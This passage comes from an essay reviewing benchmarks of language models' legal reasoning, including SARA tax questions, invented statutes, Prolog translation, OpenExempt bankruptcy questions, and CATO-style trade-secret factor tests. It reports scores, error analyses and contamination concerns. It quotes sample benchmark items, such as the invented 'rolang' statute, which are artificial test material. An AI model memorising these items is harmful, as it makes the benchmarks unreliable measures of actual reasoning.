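| Four examples | 48 | 53 |
| Four examples, "step by step" | 60 | 48 |
| Ten examples with reasoning | 57 | 57 |

The best score was 71, compared with 50 for guessing. Without the statute, GPT-3 gave 33 fewer correct answers in that set-up, but no fewer in the set-up with ten worked examples. A single score with the statute in the prompt therefore does not show that the model is using it.

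Even when given the statute, GPT-3 confused neighbouring subparagraphs. Section 152(d)(2) lists the relatives who can qualify as someone's dependents. Subparagraph (C) covers a father, a mother or an ancestor of either, and (D) covers a stepfather or stepmother. In one question, Charlie is Bob's father, Dorothy is Bob's mother, and Alice marries Charlie in 2018. GPT-3 had to say whether Alice has a relationship to Bob under subparagraph (C). It correctly worked out that Alice is Bob's stepmother and then answered yes, although stepmothers fall under (D).

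When the prompt did not include the statute, GPT-3 sometimes supplied its own version. It described subparagraph (A) as covering brothers and sisters "by whole or half blood", but (A) covers children and their descendants. Subparagraph (B) covers siblings and stepsiblings, and it does not mention half-siblings.

### What 71 out of 100 can show

GPT-3 would probably not score exactly 71% on another 100 questions of the same kind. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for its underlying accuracy. If p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions, the usual margin for a 90% interval is

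1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of questions to another. The formula uses 1.645 because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard errors of its centre. For GPT-3, p is 0.71 and n is 100, so the standard error is about 0.045 and the margin is about 0.075, or 7.5 points, giving an interval of roughly 63% to 79%. A slightly more cautious formula for small samples gives 7.6 points, which rounds to the 8 that Blair-Stanek and colleagues report.

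The whole interval is above 50%, so GPT-3 was very likely doing better than guessing. But 71 is the highest of ten scores on the same questions, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. Blair-Stanek and colleagues compared it with guessing and with the previous best system, which had scored 59. They found p-values of 0.0011 and 0.038, meaning that gaps this large would arise by chance about 0.1% and 4% of the time if there were no real difference. A simple correction for trying ten set-ups is to multiply each p-value by ten. The advantage over guessing is then still statistically significant, at about 0.01, but the advantage over the earlier system is not, at 0.38.

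Results on smaller groups of questions are much less certain. Only 28 of the 100 test questions contain no numbers, and in the best set-up GPT-3 got 18 of them right, or 64%. The reported margin is 16 points, so the interval runs from 48% to 80%, which is consistent with both guessing and quite good performance. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score on these questions to 75%, but that is only three more correct answers. On the 72 questions with numbers, the same phrase reduced the correct answers from 53 to 44. Halving the margin to 8 points would take four times as many questions without numbers, or about 112.

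### Invented statutes

GPT-3's training data evidently included the real tax code, since the model could identify eight of SARA's nine sections from their text alone. To test it on statutes that could not have been in that data, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that invents them. One invented statute begins by defining a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly as any "oxideney" or any "chastiles", and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or any "frestes".

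GPT-3 was told that Alexis is a portle and asked whether subsection (b) of the statute applies to Alexis. It wrongly answered that it does. The question only requires checking whether the word "portle" appears in subsection (b), and it doesn't.

The size of these statutes is easy to vary. Width is the number of alternatives in each definition, and depth is the number of layers of definitions. The rolang statute has a width of two and a depth of two. The program produced 1,000 questions for each size in the table, except the largest, which had 500. The answer was yes for half the questions and no for the other half.

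| Width | Depth | Correct with no examples | Correct with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 81% |

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered every question about the smallest statutes correctly. Its accuracy fell as the statutes got larger, and adding depth reduced it more than adding width. Without examples, accuracy fell less steadily with size, and the largest statutes were no harder than some of the smaller ones.

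Given no examples, GPT-3 made 2,272 errors in 9,000 runs with invented words. Of these, 2,204 were answers that a provision applied when it did not. GPT-3 was right about 99% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only about half the time when it was no. A test without questions whose correct answer was no would have made GPT-3 look nearly perfect.

Half of these runs used the same definitions as plain numbered sentences, and over all the runs GPT-3 did about equally well with both forms, so layout was not the cause. The wording of the question mattered far more. GPT-3 got 77% right when asked whether section 1001(b) is "applicable to Alexis", but 52% when asked whether Alexis is a rolang "as per section 1001(b)". Alexis is a rolang in any case, which may have made the model more likely to answer yes.

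GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these scores are out of date. The method is still useful because an invented statute tests whether a model can follow a rule without relying on knowledge of real law.

### Leaving the calculation to a logic program

SARA's Prolog program never makes an arithmetic mistake, but experts had to write it by hand. Language models can write programs themselves. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested three ways of answering SARA's 100 tax questions.

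In the direct method, the model reads the statutes and the facts of a case and works out the tax itself. In the second method, it translates both into a Prolog program, which a computer then runs. If the program crashes or takes longer than ten seconds, the system gives no answer. In the last method, the model receives a hand-written Prolog version of the statutes and the five most similar cases with their translations, so it only has to translate the facts of the new case. An answer counts as right only if it matches the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

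| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Translates statutes and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Translates statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Translates facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
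| GPT-5 | Translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |

Prolog raised o3's score by 19 points but lowered GPT-5's by 23, mostly because many of GPT-5's programs did not produce an answer. Prolog still reduced the number of wrong answers for all three models, which matters to a taxpayer who can take an unanswered question to an accountant.

The highest scores come from the method that requires the least from the model. Experts have already turned the statutes into a program, so the model doesn't have to interpret them, and the score of 87 out of 100 mainly measures how well it extracts facts from a story. The other two methods do test whether a model can apply a statute it has been given, and their best scores are almost the same, at 76 and 75.

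Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes would cost. They charged the system for any overpayment, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each question it left unanswered. On this measure, GPT-5 with the hand-written statutes cost about $16 per case and GPT-4.1 about $248, although GPT-4.1 had one more right answer. A few very large errors can outweigh many correct returns, and they also make the GPT-4.1 estimate very imprecise, with a margin of $342.

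### Scores since then

Newer models do much better than GPT-3 on the questions about whether a subsection applies. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier results, the best of which is 91.8% for DeepSeek-R1. In the paper's own tests, which also include versions of SARA with altered numbers, Gemini 3 Pro did best on these questions and GPT-5.1 did best on the tax calculations.

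Sadowski and Chudziak tested six models on 91 SARA cases that ask for an amount, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the right figure. GPT-5 mini scored 96.7%, and Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 scored between 89% and 94%. When answers had to be within 1%, Qwen3.7-Plus scored highest, at 90.1%.

The 10% tolerance can hide a legal mistake. If a model omits Alice's exemption for Bob, it arrives at $7,181 instead of $6,621, which is 8.5% too high but still counts as correct. Holzenberger and colleagues were more lenient in 2020, accepting any answer off by less than $5,000 or 10%, whichever was greater. Exact scores, like those of Jurayj and colleagues, better measure whether a model followed every step.

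Two of the six models did far worse. GPT-5.2 was within 10% on 29.7% of the cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17.9%. Both ran in a default mode that answers without step-by-step reasoning, and the required format allowed only a single number, so they could not write out the calculation. Their scores would be a poor guide to how well they can do when they can work through it.

Complete tax returns remain harder. *Law And Order* (2026) includes results for GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 51 returns for the 2025 tax year, some of which include state taxes. The models worked directly from the taxpayer's details and the tax instructions. GPT-6 scored between 38% and 88% on four measures, and the two Claude models scored between 40% and about 87%. A complete return has many lines, so a model can get most lines right and still produce few flawless returns.

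### Reading, cross-references and arithmetic

A wrong total does not show which step failed. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) breaks the task into four parts: finding the placeholders in a subsection, such as "a taxpayer"; working out which of them refer to the same person or thing; following the links to other subsections; and filling in the placeholders from the story.

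The links between provisions are harder to follow than they look. The taxpayer in section 152(b)(1) becomes the dependent in section 152(a), so a reader who keeps that person in the same role will get the wrong result. Many links are also implicit. Section 151 allows deductions in computing "taxable income" but doesn't cite section 63, which defines the term. In SARA, 44 subsections contain an implicit reference to another section, and 34 contain an explicit one.

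Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, took a set of 35 especially hard SARA tax sums and sorted the errors that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 made on questions all three had failed on every attempt. When the models wrote Prolog without examples, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status or dependent, 35% were wrong rules, and 13% were numerical. With examples, the numerical share was 22%. Prolog did the calculating, so arithmetic probably causes a larger share of errors when a model works out the sums itself.

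The best general-purpose model answered only 44% of these 35 questions correctly, with a margin of error of about 16 points at the 95% confidence level. This is consistent with the much higher scores on SARA as a whole, because the hard set included only questions that leading models answered incorrectly in at least one of six attempts. Reviewers then removed the noisy or ambiguous ones.

A search tool should help if the trouble is finding the right provision in a long text. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file and let the model search it, read parts of it and run calculations. On the same hard tax sums, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60%, and the score of the large open model Qwen3.5-397B rose from 53% to 77%. The score of the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%.

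Search is only one possible reason for the gains. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off, so the tools also let it work in stages, which it could not otherwise do. The losses are also hard to interpret, because attempts that exceeded the ten-minute limit got no credit. With these tools, about a quarter of the open models' attempts across all the tests ran out of time.

Sadowski and Chudziak added contradictions to the stories to test whether models would detect them. In Alice's case, one sentence states that she and Bob file jointly and another that they file separately. A joint return uses a different tax table and a larger deduction, so the question no longer has an answer. The prompt allowed the model to give none, but GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621. Across 108 contradictory stories, the four most accurate models gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time, though they nearly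 always detected it when a necessary number was missing.

The same four models found 75% to 83% of the contradictions when prompted to check the facts instead of calculating the tax. They could recognise the contradictions but mostly did not act on them while solving the case. A law student would lose marks for overlooking two incompatible facts, but ordinary SARA questions contain no such contradictions.

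### Long chains of rules

SARA has a fixed number of questions, and writing more takes expert work. In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates questions about American bankruptcy law on demand. Exemption statutes let someone who files for bankruptcy protect certain property from creditors. They differ from state to state and usually have dollar limits.

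Legal experts labelled more than 500 possessions, from cars to household goods, with the exemptions that cover them, and encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states. A program picks possessions and a history of past homes, turns them into a story using sentences checked by a legal professional, and computes the answer. Servantez and colleagues used the program to make a benchmark of 9,765 questions and tested 13 models.

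The questions follow the steps a lawyer would take. The model decides which state's law applies, matches each possession to the exemptions that cover it, and applies the dollar limits. It then works out how to protect as much property as possible. Suppose one exemption protects up to $4,450 of a car's value and another protects up to $1,000 of any one item. A debtor owns a car worth $5,000 and a guitar worth $900. Using the second exemption for the guitar protects $900, while using it for the car would protect only the remaining $550. With eight possessions and several overlapping exemptions, the model has many more combinations to compare.

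Because the steps are separate, the benchmark can show at which step a model fails. For the complete plan, GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1 on the basic questions, 0.74 on the intermediate ones and 0.40 on the advanced ones. No model scored above 0.63 on any of the five tasks at the advanced level.

The choice of state law depends on where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing. The models that reason step by step were almost perfect when the debtor had lived in one place and only slightly worse with two, but each one's score fell by at least 0.145 when the number of homes rose from three to four. The number of possessions had less effect on the strongest models. GPT-5's score on the complete plan fell by only 0.034 when the possessions rose from two to eight, while the smaller Llama-4-Scout's fell by 0.348.

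Irrelevant facts lowered scores most on the last task in the chain, the complete plan. In one story, a debtor spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course, which does not change where the debtor legally lives. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly ignored such details in the simpler tasks, but the same details lowered their scores on the complete plan. This suggests that how well a model spots irrelevant facts depends on how much else it has to do.

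Giving a model the correct answers to the early steps usually helped with the later ones, so some failures came from earlier mistakes. But four of the six reasoning models got worse at calculating the value of unprotected property when the prompt included correct earlier steps. Servantez and colleagues suspect that training has made these models better at solving a problem from the beginning than at continuing from a partial solution. They did not test that explanation. The models they used date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may fail at different steps.

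### What a single right answer leaves out

These tests have definite answers because the researchers removed much of what lawyers argue about. Servantez and colleagues left out exemptions with subjective standards, such as those protecting only "reasonably necessary" property. They also removed references to outside law or copied in the relevant text. Holzenberger and colleagues chose tax sections with good supporting regulations and edited them to stand alone. They acknowledge that legal reasoning usually also involves regulations and earlier court decisions.

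The mobility-aid exception in the Elm Park statute would be too open-ended for such a test. SARA and OpenExempt also include nothing like Hill and Vukadin's exercises with legislative history, so a model could score 100% on both without having to identify a statute's purpose.

*DeonticBench* goes a little further, adding harder questions of judgement from 242 American immigration appeals in which officials had weighed several legal criteria. It treats the appeals office's decision as the right answer, so it marks a model wrong for disagreeing, even if the model's argument would have persuaded another official.

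None of the papers on SARA, the invented statutes or OpenExempt reports human scores on the same questions. Holzenberger and colleagues tested two lawyers on a different task, picking out legal terms in short passages from court opinions. The lawyers scored lower than a small language model, largely because the right answers depended on which terms a particular legal dictionary includes. Jurayj and colleagues cite the $270 and 13 hours that an average American spends on a tax return, but these figures don't measure accuracy. Servantez and colleagues describe bankruptcy exemptions as challenging even for legal professionals but don't report how professionals did.

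Collecting a human baseline for SARA would not be especially hard, since its nine sections total about 4,400 words and the stories in its 100 test questions average 42 words.

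## Can a model argue from an earlier case?

The Elm Park statute makes it clear that a scooter's top speed matters and its colour does not. Earlier decisions are less explicit. In *Lowe*, the court relied on the moped's speed but left open how fast is too fast and whether a much lighter machine would be acceptable. An examiner marking Dana's and the warden's arguments about the scooter has to decide which similarities are legally relevant, and reading the precedent more closely will not settle that.

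Everyday resemblance is a poor guide to which cases are legally similar. *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon's history of research on computer reasoning with legal cases, mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. All of them were dangerous in a way that people could not see. A program that compared objects by shape or use would never have grouped them together.

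### Sunstein's argument

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this difficulty to argue, in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001), that the computers of the time could not reason by analogy in law.

Sunstein imagines a state where employers can fire people for any reason, except that the courts protect employees who claim workers' compensation, help the police investigate their employer or refuse to commit a crime. The courts have refused to protect employees who smoke on the premises, report a bank's possible regulatory violations or campaign for political candidates outside work. An airline then fires a copilot for refusing to fly a plane the copilot believed was unsafe. Is the firing lawful?

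The copilot resembles the employee who refused to commit a crime, because in both cases the employer's conduct threatens to injure other people. The copilot also resembles the employee who reported the bank, although a plane crash would be far worse than a regulatory violation. Counting similarities won't settle the matter. Sunstein suggests two principles that would:

- An employer may never fire an employee for an objectively reasonable judgement that some action is necessary to save lives.
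- An employer may always fire an employee for refusing a superior's reasonable order, as long as the order relates to the job and does not require a crime.

Both principles fit all six precedents, but they point to different results for the copilot. To choose between them, a court has to decide which is better by asking whether protecting copilots would make flying safer or let them veto flights when safety is barely at stake. Suber's number strings pose a similar problem, but nothing of value depends on which number the judge circles.

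Sunstein argued that a precedent is relevantly similar to a new case only in light of a principle that justifies the precedent, and that choosing the principle requires a value judgement. The programs of 2001 could retrieve and compare cases but could not make value judgements, so they could not reason by analogy. Sunstein accepted that they could still be useful as better legal search engines.

Sunstein also made an exception for precedents that leave no room for choice. If a court has protected an employee who reported an employer's drug use to the authorities, no plausible principle would deny protection to one who reported tax fraud, and a program with enough precedents could resolve such a case. Sunstein thought that computers might one day propose principles and give reasons for preferring one of them.

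Language models now argue from earlier cases on request. In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) predicted that analogical reasoning about novel situations would probably remain infeasible for machines, because it depends on common-sense knowledge that programmers would have to write down comprehensively. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from ordinary text. They also do well on legal questions that call for judgement. In a blind study by Salinas et al. (2026), sixteen law professors preferred models' short answers to contracts questions over other professors' answers about 75% of the time. The study doesn't show that models are good at choosing principles for precedents, but Sunstein's description of what software can do is out of date.

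The point about relevance still holds, and it makes analogical answers hard to mark. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Sunstein (2021) divides legal analogy into five steps and calls finding the principle the crucial and most difficult one. An answer key for the copilot's case would have to take a position on which principle applies.

### Factors, from HYPO to CATO

Test-makers can avoid taking sides in each case if experts agree beforehand on which kinds of fact matter. HYPO, the program that Sunstein criticised, worked this way. Kevin Ashley developed it with Edwina Rissland in the 1980s for American trade-secret law, which lets a business sue someone who misuses valuable information that the business has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Defendants often reply that they developed the information themselves or could have got it from a legitimate source.

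HYPO compared cases on 13 dimensions. A typical dimension, such as how well the plaintiff protected the information, is a scale from the plaintiff's strongest position to the defendant's. The program had 33 precedents. It ranked precedent A above precedent B only if A shared with the new case every dimension that B did and at least one more, so sharing a larger number of dimensions was not enough.

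Bench-Capon illustrates this with a dispute between two makers of blind rivets, *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.* The precedent *Space Aero* shared three dimensions with the rivet case, and another precedent, *Automated Systems*, shared only two. HYPO ranked neither above the other because *Automated Systems* shared a dimension that *Space Aero* did not.

HYPO then set out an argument in three parts. USM, the plaintiff, cites *Space Aero*, a case in which the plaintiff won. Marson replies that USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, and cites *Automated Systems*, which the defendant won. In its rebuttal, USM can distinguish *Automated Systems*, or cite other precedents to show that disclosure to outsiders does not always defeat a plaintiff's claim.

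In the 1990s, Ashley and Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students this kind of argument. They replaced the dimensions with 26 factors and analysed 148 cases. A factor is a type of fact that favours one side, and a case either has it or does not. This makes cases easy to compare, but it leaves out arguments about whether a factor applies. Two lawyers might disagree about whether a lock on one door amounts to a security measure, for example, but in CATO an analyst has already decided.

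*Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) gives a worked example of the comparison. Tony Mason, a tavern owner, invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade and sued the Jack Daniel's distillery for marketing an identical one. Mason's side cites *Boeing*, a case that Boeing won as plaintiff, and a student has to distinguish it on behalf of the distillery.

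| Factor | Favours | In Mason's case | In *Boeing* | Distinction for the distillery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No |
| F16: others could reverse-engineer the product | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
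| F4: defendant agreed not to disclose | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| F12: plaintiff restricted what outsiders could disclose | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| F14: defendant used restricted materials | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| F15: only the plaintiff made the product | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| F18: the products were identical | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| F10: plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant | No | Yes | No |

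The cases differ in seven factors, but only four of these are distinctions. The identical drinks make Mason's case stronger than Boeing's, so a student who brings them up helps the other side. According to Desai and Ashley, law professors find that students often understand this only superficially.

CATO also arranged the factors in a hierarchy under broader legal concerns, which lets a lawyer downplay a distinction. If the distillery points out that it never agreed to keep the recipe secret, Mason can answer that it knew the recipe was confidential. Both facts bear on whether the two sides had a confidential relationship.

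### CATO in the classroom

In *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, Aleven and Ashley (1997) tested CATO for three weeks in a legal writing course at the University of Pittsburgh School of Law. Selected first-year students learned with CATO, while a control group learned in small groups from a highly experienced instructor. The CATO students made statistically significant gains in basic skills, similar to those of the control group, but were less well prepared to write a legal memo. Aleven reports the same pattern in *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation* and concludes that students should work on complex problems from the start, as well as practising the components separately.

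Desai and Ashley later tested two versions of CATO on 45 college seniors who had places at law school. They randomly assigned 23 students to the original program, which explains why an argument fails. The other 22 used a version with a simulated courtroom, where the student plays the lawyer Perry Mason and an opponent takes advantage of any mistakes. Everyone had eight two-hour sessions over about a month, and the teaching differed between the groups only in the last two sessions.

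The students then took a six-question test. The director of the law school's legal writing program graded the answers to five questions from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, and the researchers scored the other question by counting the factors that students remembered. The groups did not differ significantly on the first five questions, but the courtroom group did significantly better on the last question, which applied the same skills to copyright law, a subject new to the students. The reported t-statistic of 3.87, with 7.1 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, which is still below 0.05 when multiplied by six to allow for the six questions.

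The dropout rate is a more serious problem. Only 15 students from the courtroom group and 7 from the other group provided usable results, so the difference between the groups could be due to which students stayed. Since every participant used some version of CATO, the experiment also can't show how much either version improved on ordinary teaching.

### Three tasks with an answer key

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) turned CATO's method into a test for language models. They divided the search for a good distinction into three tasks: finding the distinctions, analysing what each one supports, and selecting the significant ones.

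In the worked example, Company A sues a former employee for taking a trade secret. The employee knew the information was confidential (factor F21), which favours the company. But Company A took no security measures (F19) and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement (F23), which both favour the employee. In the precedent, Company B lost a similar lawsuit because it took no security measures, so the precedent's only factor is F19.

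Company A needs a reason not to follow the precedent. It could use a factor that helped the winner of the precedent and is missing from the new case, or a factor in the new case that would have helped the loser. F19 is in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. F23 is a difference, but it favours the employee, and the defendant in the precedent won without it. That leaves F21 as the only distinction.

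The model next has to work out what F21 supports. In the hierarchy, F21 is evidence that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which is in turn evidence of a confidential relationship. A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if the other case has no effective support for the same concern, and an opponent can downplay it if the other case has an alternative factor that supports the concern. Company B had no factor to show that its employee had notice, so Company A can emphasise F21 and the employee cannot downplay it.

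A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. F21 meets both conditions, so the correct answer to the final task is F21 alone. If Company B had given its employee a written warning, and the hierarchy had a factor for warnings under the same concern, the employee could downplay F21 and it would no longer be significant.

In the test items, one factor can support several concerns, so a lawyer may be able to emphasise it under one concern while the opponent downplays it under another. If so, the factor is not significant. The links between factors and concerns also vary in strength. For example, security measures are strong evidence that a company tried to keep its information secret, while a waiver of confidentiality is only weak evidence that it did not. When a case has both, the security measures block the waiver, which provides no effective support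 on that concern.

Zhang and colleagues used one program to generate 253 items for each task, with four factors in each case, and another to compute the answers from the rules. The prompts presented the factors as codes and included definitions, a procedure to follow and a worked example. The prompts for the two later tasks also included the hierarchy.

| Model | Finds all distinctions | Analyses one distinction | Finds all significant distinctions |
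|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

Every model found all the distinctions in every item, so none made the student's mistake of citing the identical drinks. But none correctly identified which distinctions were significant in much more than a third of the items.

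Part of this fall is due to strict scoring. In the final task, misjudging a single distinction makes the whole answer wrong. An item that Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail has four distinctions. If Qwen3 with reasoning judged each of four distinctions correctly 78.7% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four right in about 38% of items (0.787⁴). Its actual score was 34%, so strict scoring may account for nearly all of the fall.

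That can't fully explain GPT-5's score. The same calculation gives a predicted score of 72% for four distinctions and 52% for eight, the most that two cases with four factors each can produce. Even 52% is more than twice GPT-5's actual score. GPT-5 evidently had trouble doing all the steps together, or the items in the final task were harder in some other way.

A single oversight led gpt-oss-120b to answer one item incorrectly. The model labeled F18, identical products, as significant on the grounds that nothing in the precedent supported the same concerns. But the precedent included F22, the use of invasive techniques to get the information, which supports one of those concerns by a different route through the hierarchy. The defendant could therefore downplay F18.

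### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Five of the six models write out reasoning before they answer. Zhang and colleagues measured its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that models tended to write more when they got the answer wrong.

| Model | One distinction: right | One distinction: wrong | All significant distinctions: right | All significant distinctions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
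| GPT-5 | 3,081 | 4,456 | 6,126 | 7,355 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 9,246 | 10,872 | 15,393 | 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,568 | 1,865 | 3,607 | 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,088 | 5,250 | 15,263 | 15,290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,977 | 2,951 | 7,371 | 6,896 |

The pattern is clear for only three of the five models, although Zhang and colleagues call it consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no difference on the final task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly more when it was right.

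They suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops on hard items. A simpler explanation is that hard items both take longer and cause more mistakes. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by having a model attempt the same item many times and checking whether its longer attempts are less accurate.

Reasoning seems to help a great deal overall. Of the two versions of Qwen3, the one that reasons scored 48.6 percentage points higher on single distinctions and 34 points higher on the final task, but its training also differed in other ways.

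### What the factor list does for the model

The obvious objection is that the experts who wrote the list of factors have already done the hardest part of the reasoning. They chose which facts matter, decided which side each one favours and linked them to legal concerns. The model never has to find a principle, which Sunstein considers the crucial step. For Dana's case, experts would already have listed "light machine" and "injured rider" as factors in the rider's favour. The model could compare the scooter with the moped in *Lowe*, but it would not have to argue that a sprained ankle should count at all.

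A strength of the test is that it isolates one skill. A wrong answer can't come from misreading a long story or not knowing trade-secret law, since the prompt contains everything the model needs. A program creates the cases by combining factors, so a model is unlikely to have seen the same pair in its training text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models have the same weakness in ordinary legal work, where it is harder to notice because models can adapt existing solutions.

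Their experiment does not test that suspicion. A page of factor codes and a diagram written in code look little like a legal opinion, and a model might lose track of a link in the diagram but follow the same argument in prose. A lawyer might have the same trouble, but the paper reports no human scores. Rewriting the items as short stories, with the same factors and correct answers, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the format.

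The model would then have to find the factors itself. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked inside three small open models for information that might help with this. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether a passage contains a given factor.

The study used 6,992 short passages that each expressed a factor, such as a company keeping its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, and 901 passages that expressed none. One language model wrote the passages, a second labelled them and a third settled disagreements. In a blind check of 220 passages, the human and model labels agreed on 217.

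The probes detected all 26 factors almost perfectly in all three models, with AUC scores from 0.998 to 1. The AUC is the chance that a probe rates a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Zhang and Ashley also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. For each factor, a single well-chosen feature was enough to detect it with a score above 0.86.

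A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages did nearly as well, so the probes may have detected typical wording instead of a legal concept. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single indicator of two different factors in a lawsuit, "others could reverse-engineer the product" and "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the models use any of these features when comparing cases. One way to test this would be to suppress a feature and check whether the model's answers change.

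Researchers can also make an analogy checkable by using a statute to determine what is relevant. *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with SARA, the set of tax-law questions, by combining two of the original questions into each new item. Since one question can be paired with many others, the data set became about a hundred times larger. The new task was roughly as hard for models as the old one. The model has to relate one case to another, but the tax code already determines which facts matter, so this task, too, leaves out the choice of principle.

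In a written workbook exercise, like the two analogical ones that Peoples gave to five systems, the writer has to work out which facts mattered to the earlier court and argue for a principle that covers the new case. A teacher can give credit for a good principle that nobody had thought of, which is impossible with an answer key based on factors. But a teacher can also overlook a missing distinction in a fluent answer, and another teacher may not find the principle convincing. A factor test catches every missing distinction on its list and gives the same mark each time.

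The 1997 trial of CATO included a small comparison of the two kinds of task. Aleven and Ashley submitted the program's answers along with the students' answers for blind grading. CATO was one of the best in the class on the test of argument skills, but below average on the legal memo.

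## Does a high score show reasoning or recall?

A program generated the trade-secret cases in the factor test, so they were new to the models. Most law-school exercises lack this safeguard against recall. Language models train on much of the public internet, and if that text includes a test's questions or answers, a model may score well by remembering them. Researchers call this contamination, although *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition of the term.

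Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, define contamination broadly. They count paraphrases, translations and discussions of a question as well as exact copies, and they list teaching materials and written-up solutions among the ways answers get into training text.

AI models could easily have seen law exercises and their answers in training. Hill and Vukadin print sample answers to half of their exercises, and Glannon explains every answer in the civil procedure guide. Statutes, court opinions and decades of debate about the hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a park are free online. AI companies rarely publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't check whether it includes a particular workbook.

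A model may have seen an exercise before in several senses. It may have seen the exact question and its sample answer, such as a workbook's question about Dana's scooter. It may have seen only the rule, as GPT-3 had evidently seen the tax code. Or it may have seen neither, but learned the usual pattern of answers from hundreds of similar problems about prams, ambulances and bicycles in parks.

Only the first of these is like having a stolen answer key. Students are supposed to know the rules before an exam, and they work through old problems to learn the patterns. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026), a study of logic puzzles, treats memorisation as the extreme case of matching a task to a familiar template. For legal exercises, the important question is whether a model still gets the right answer when a problem looks familiar but the rule is different.

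### Do models recognise the questions?

Kordjamshidi and colleagues gave 13 models a quiz about the SARA tax questions. Each item showed an original question and three copies in which another model had replaced a few words with synonyms, such as "equivalent to $0" for "equal to $0". The model being tested had to pick the original or answer "none".

Models tend to favour certain letters in multiple-choice tests. To find these habits, the researchers first ran the quiz with four altered copies and no original. They then put the originals under the letters that each model rarely chose, and corrected for guessing with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

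κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of originals that the model picked, and pₑ is how often it picked the same letter when there was no original. If a model picks 92% of the originals placed under a letter, and picks that letter 10% of the time when there is no original, κ is (0.92 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 91%.

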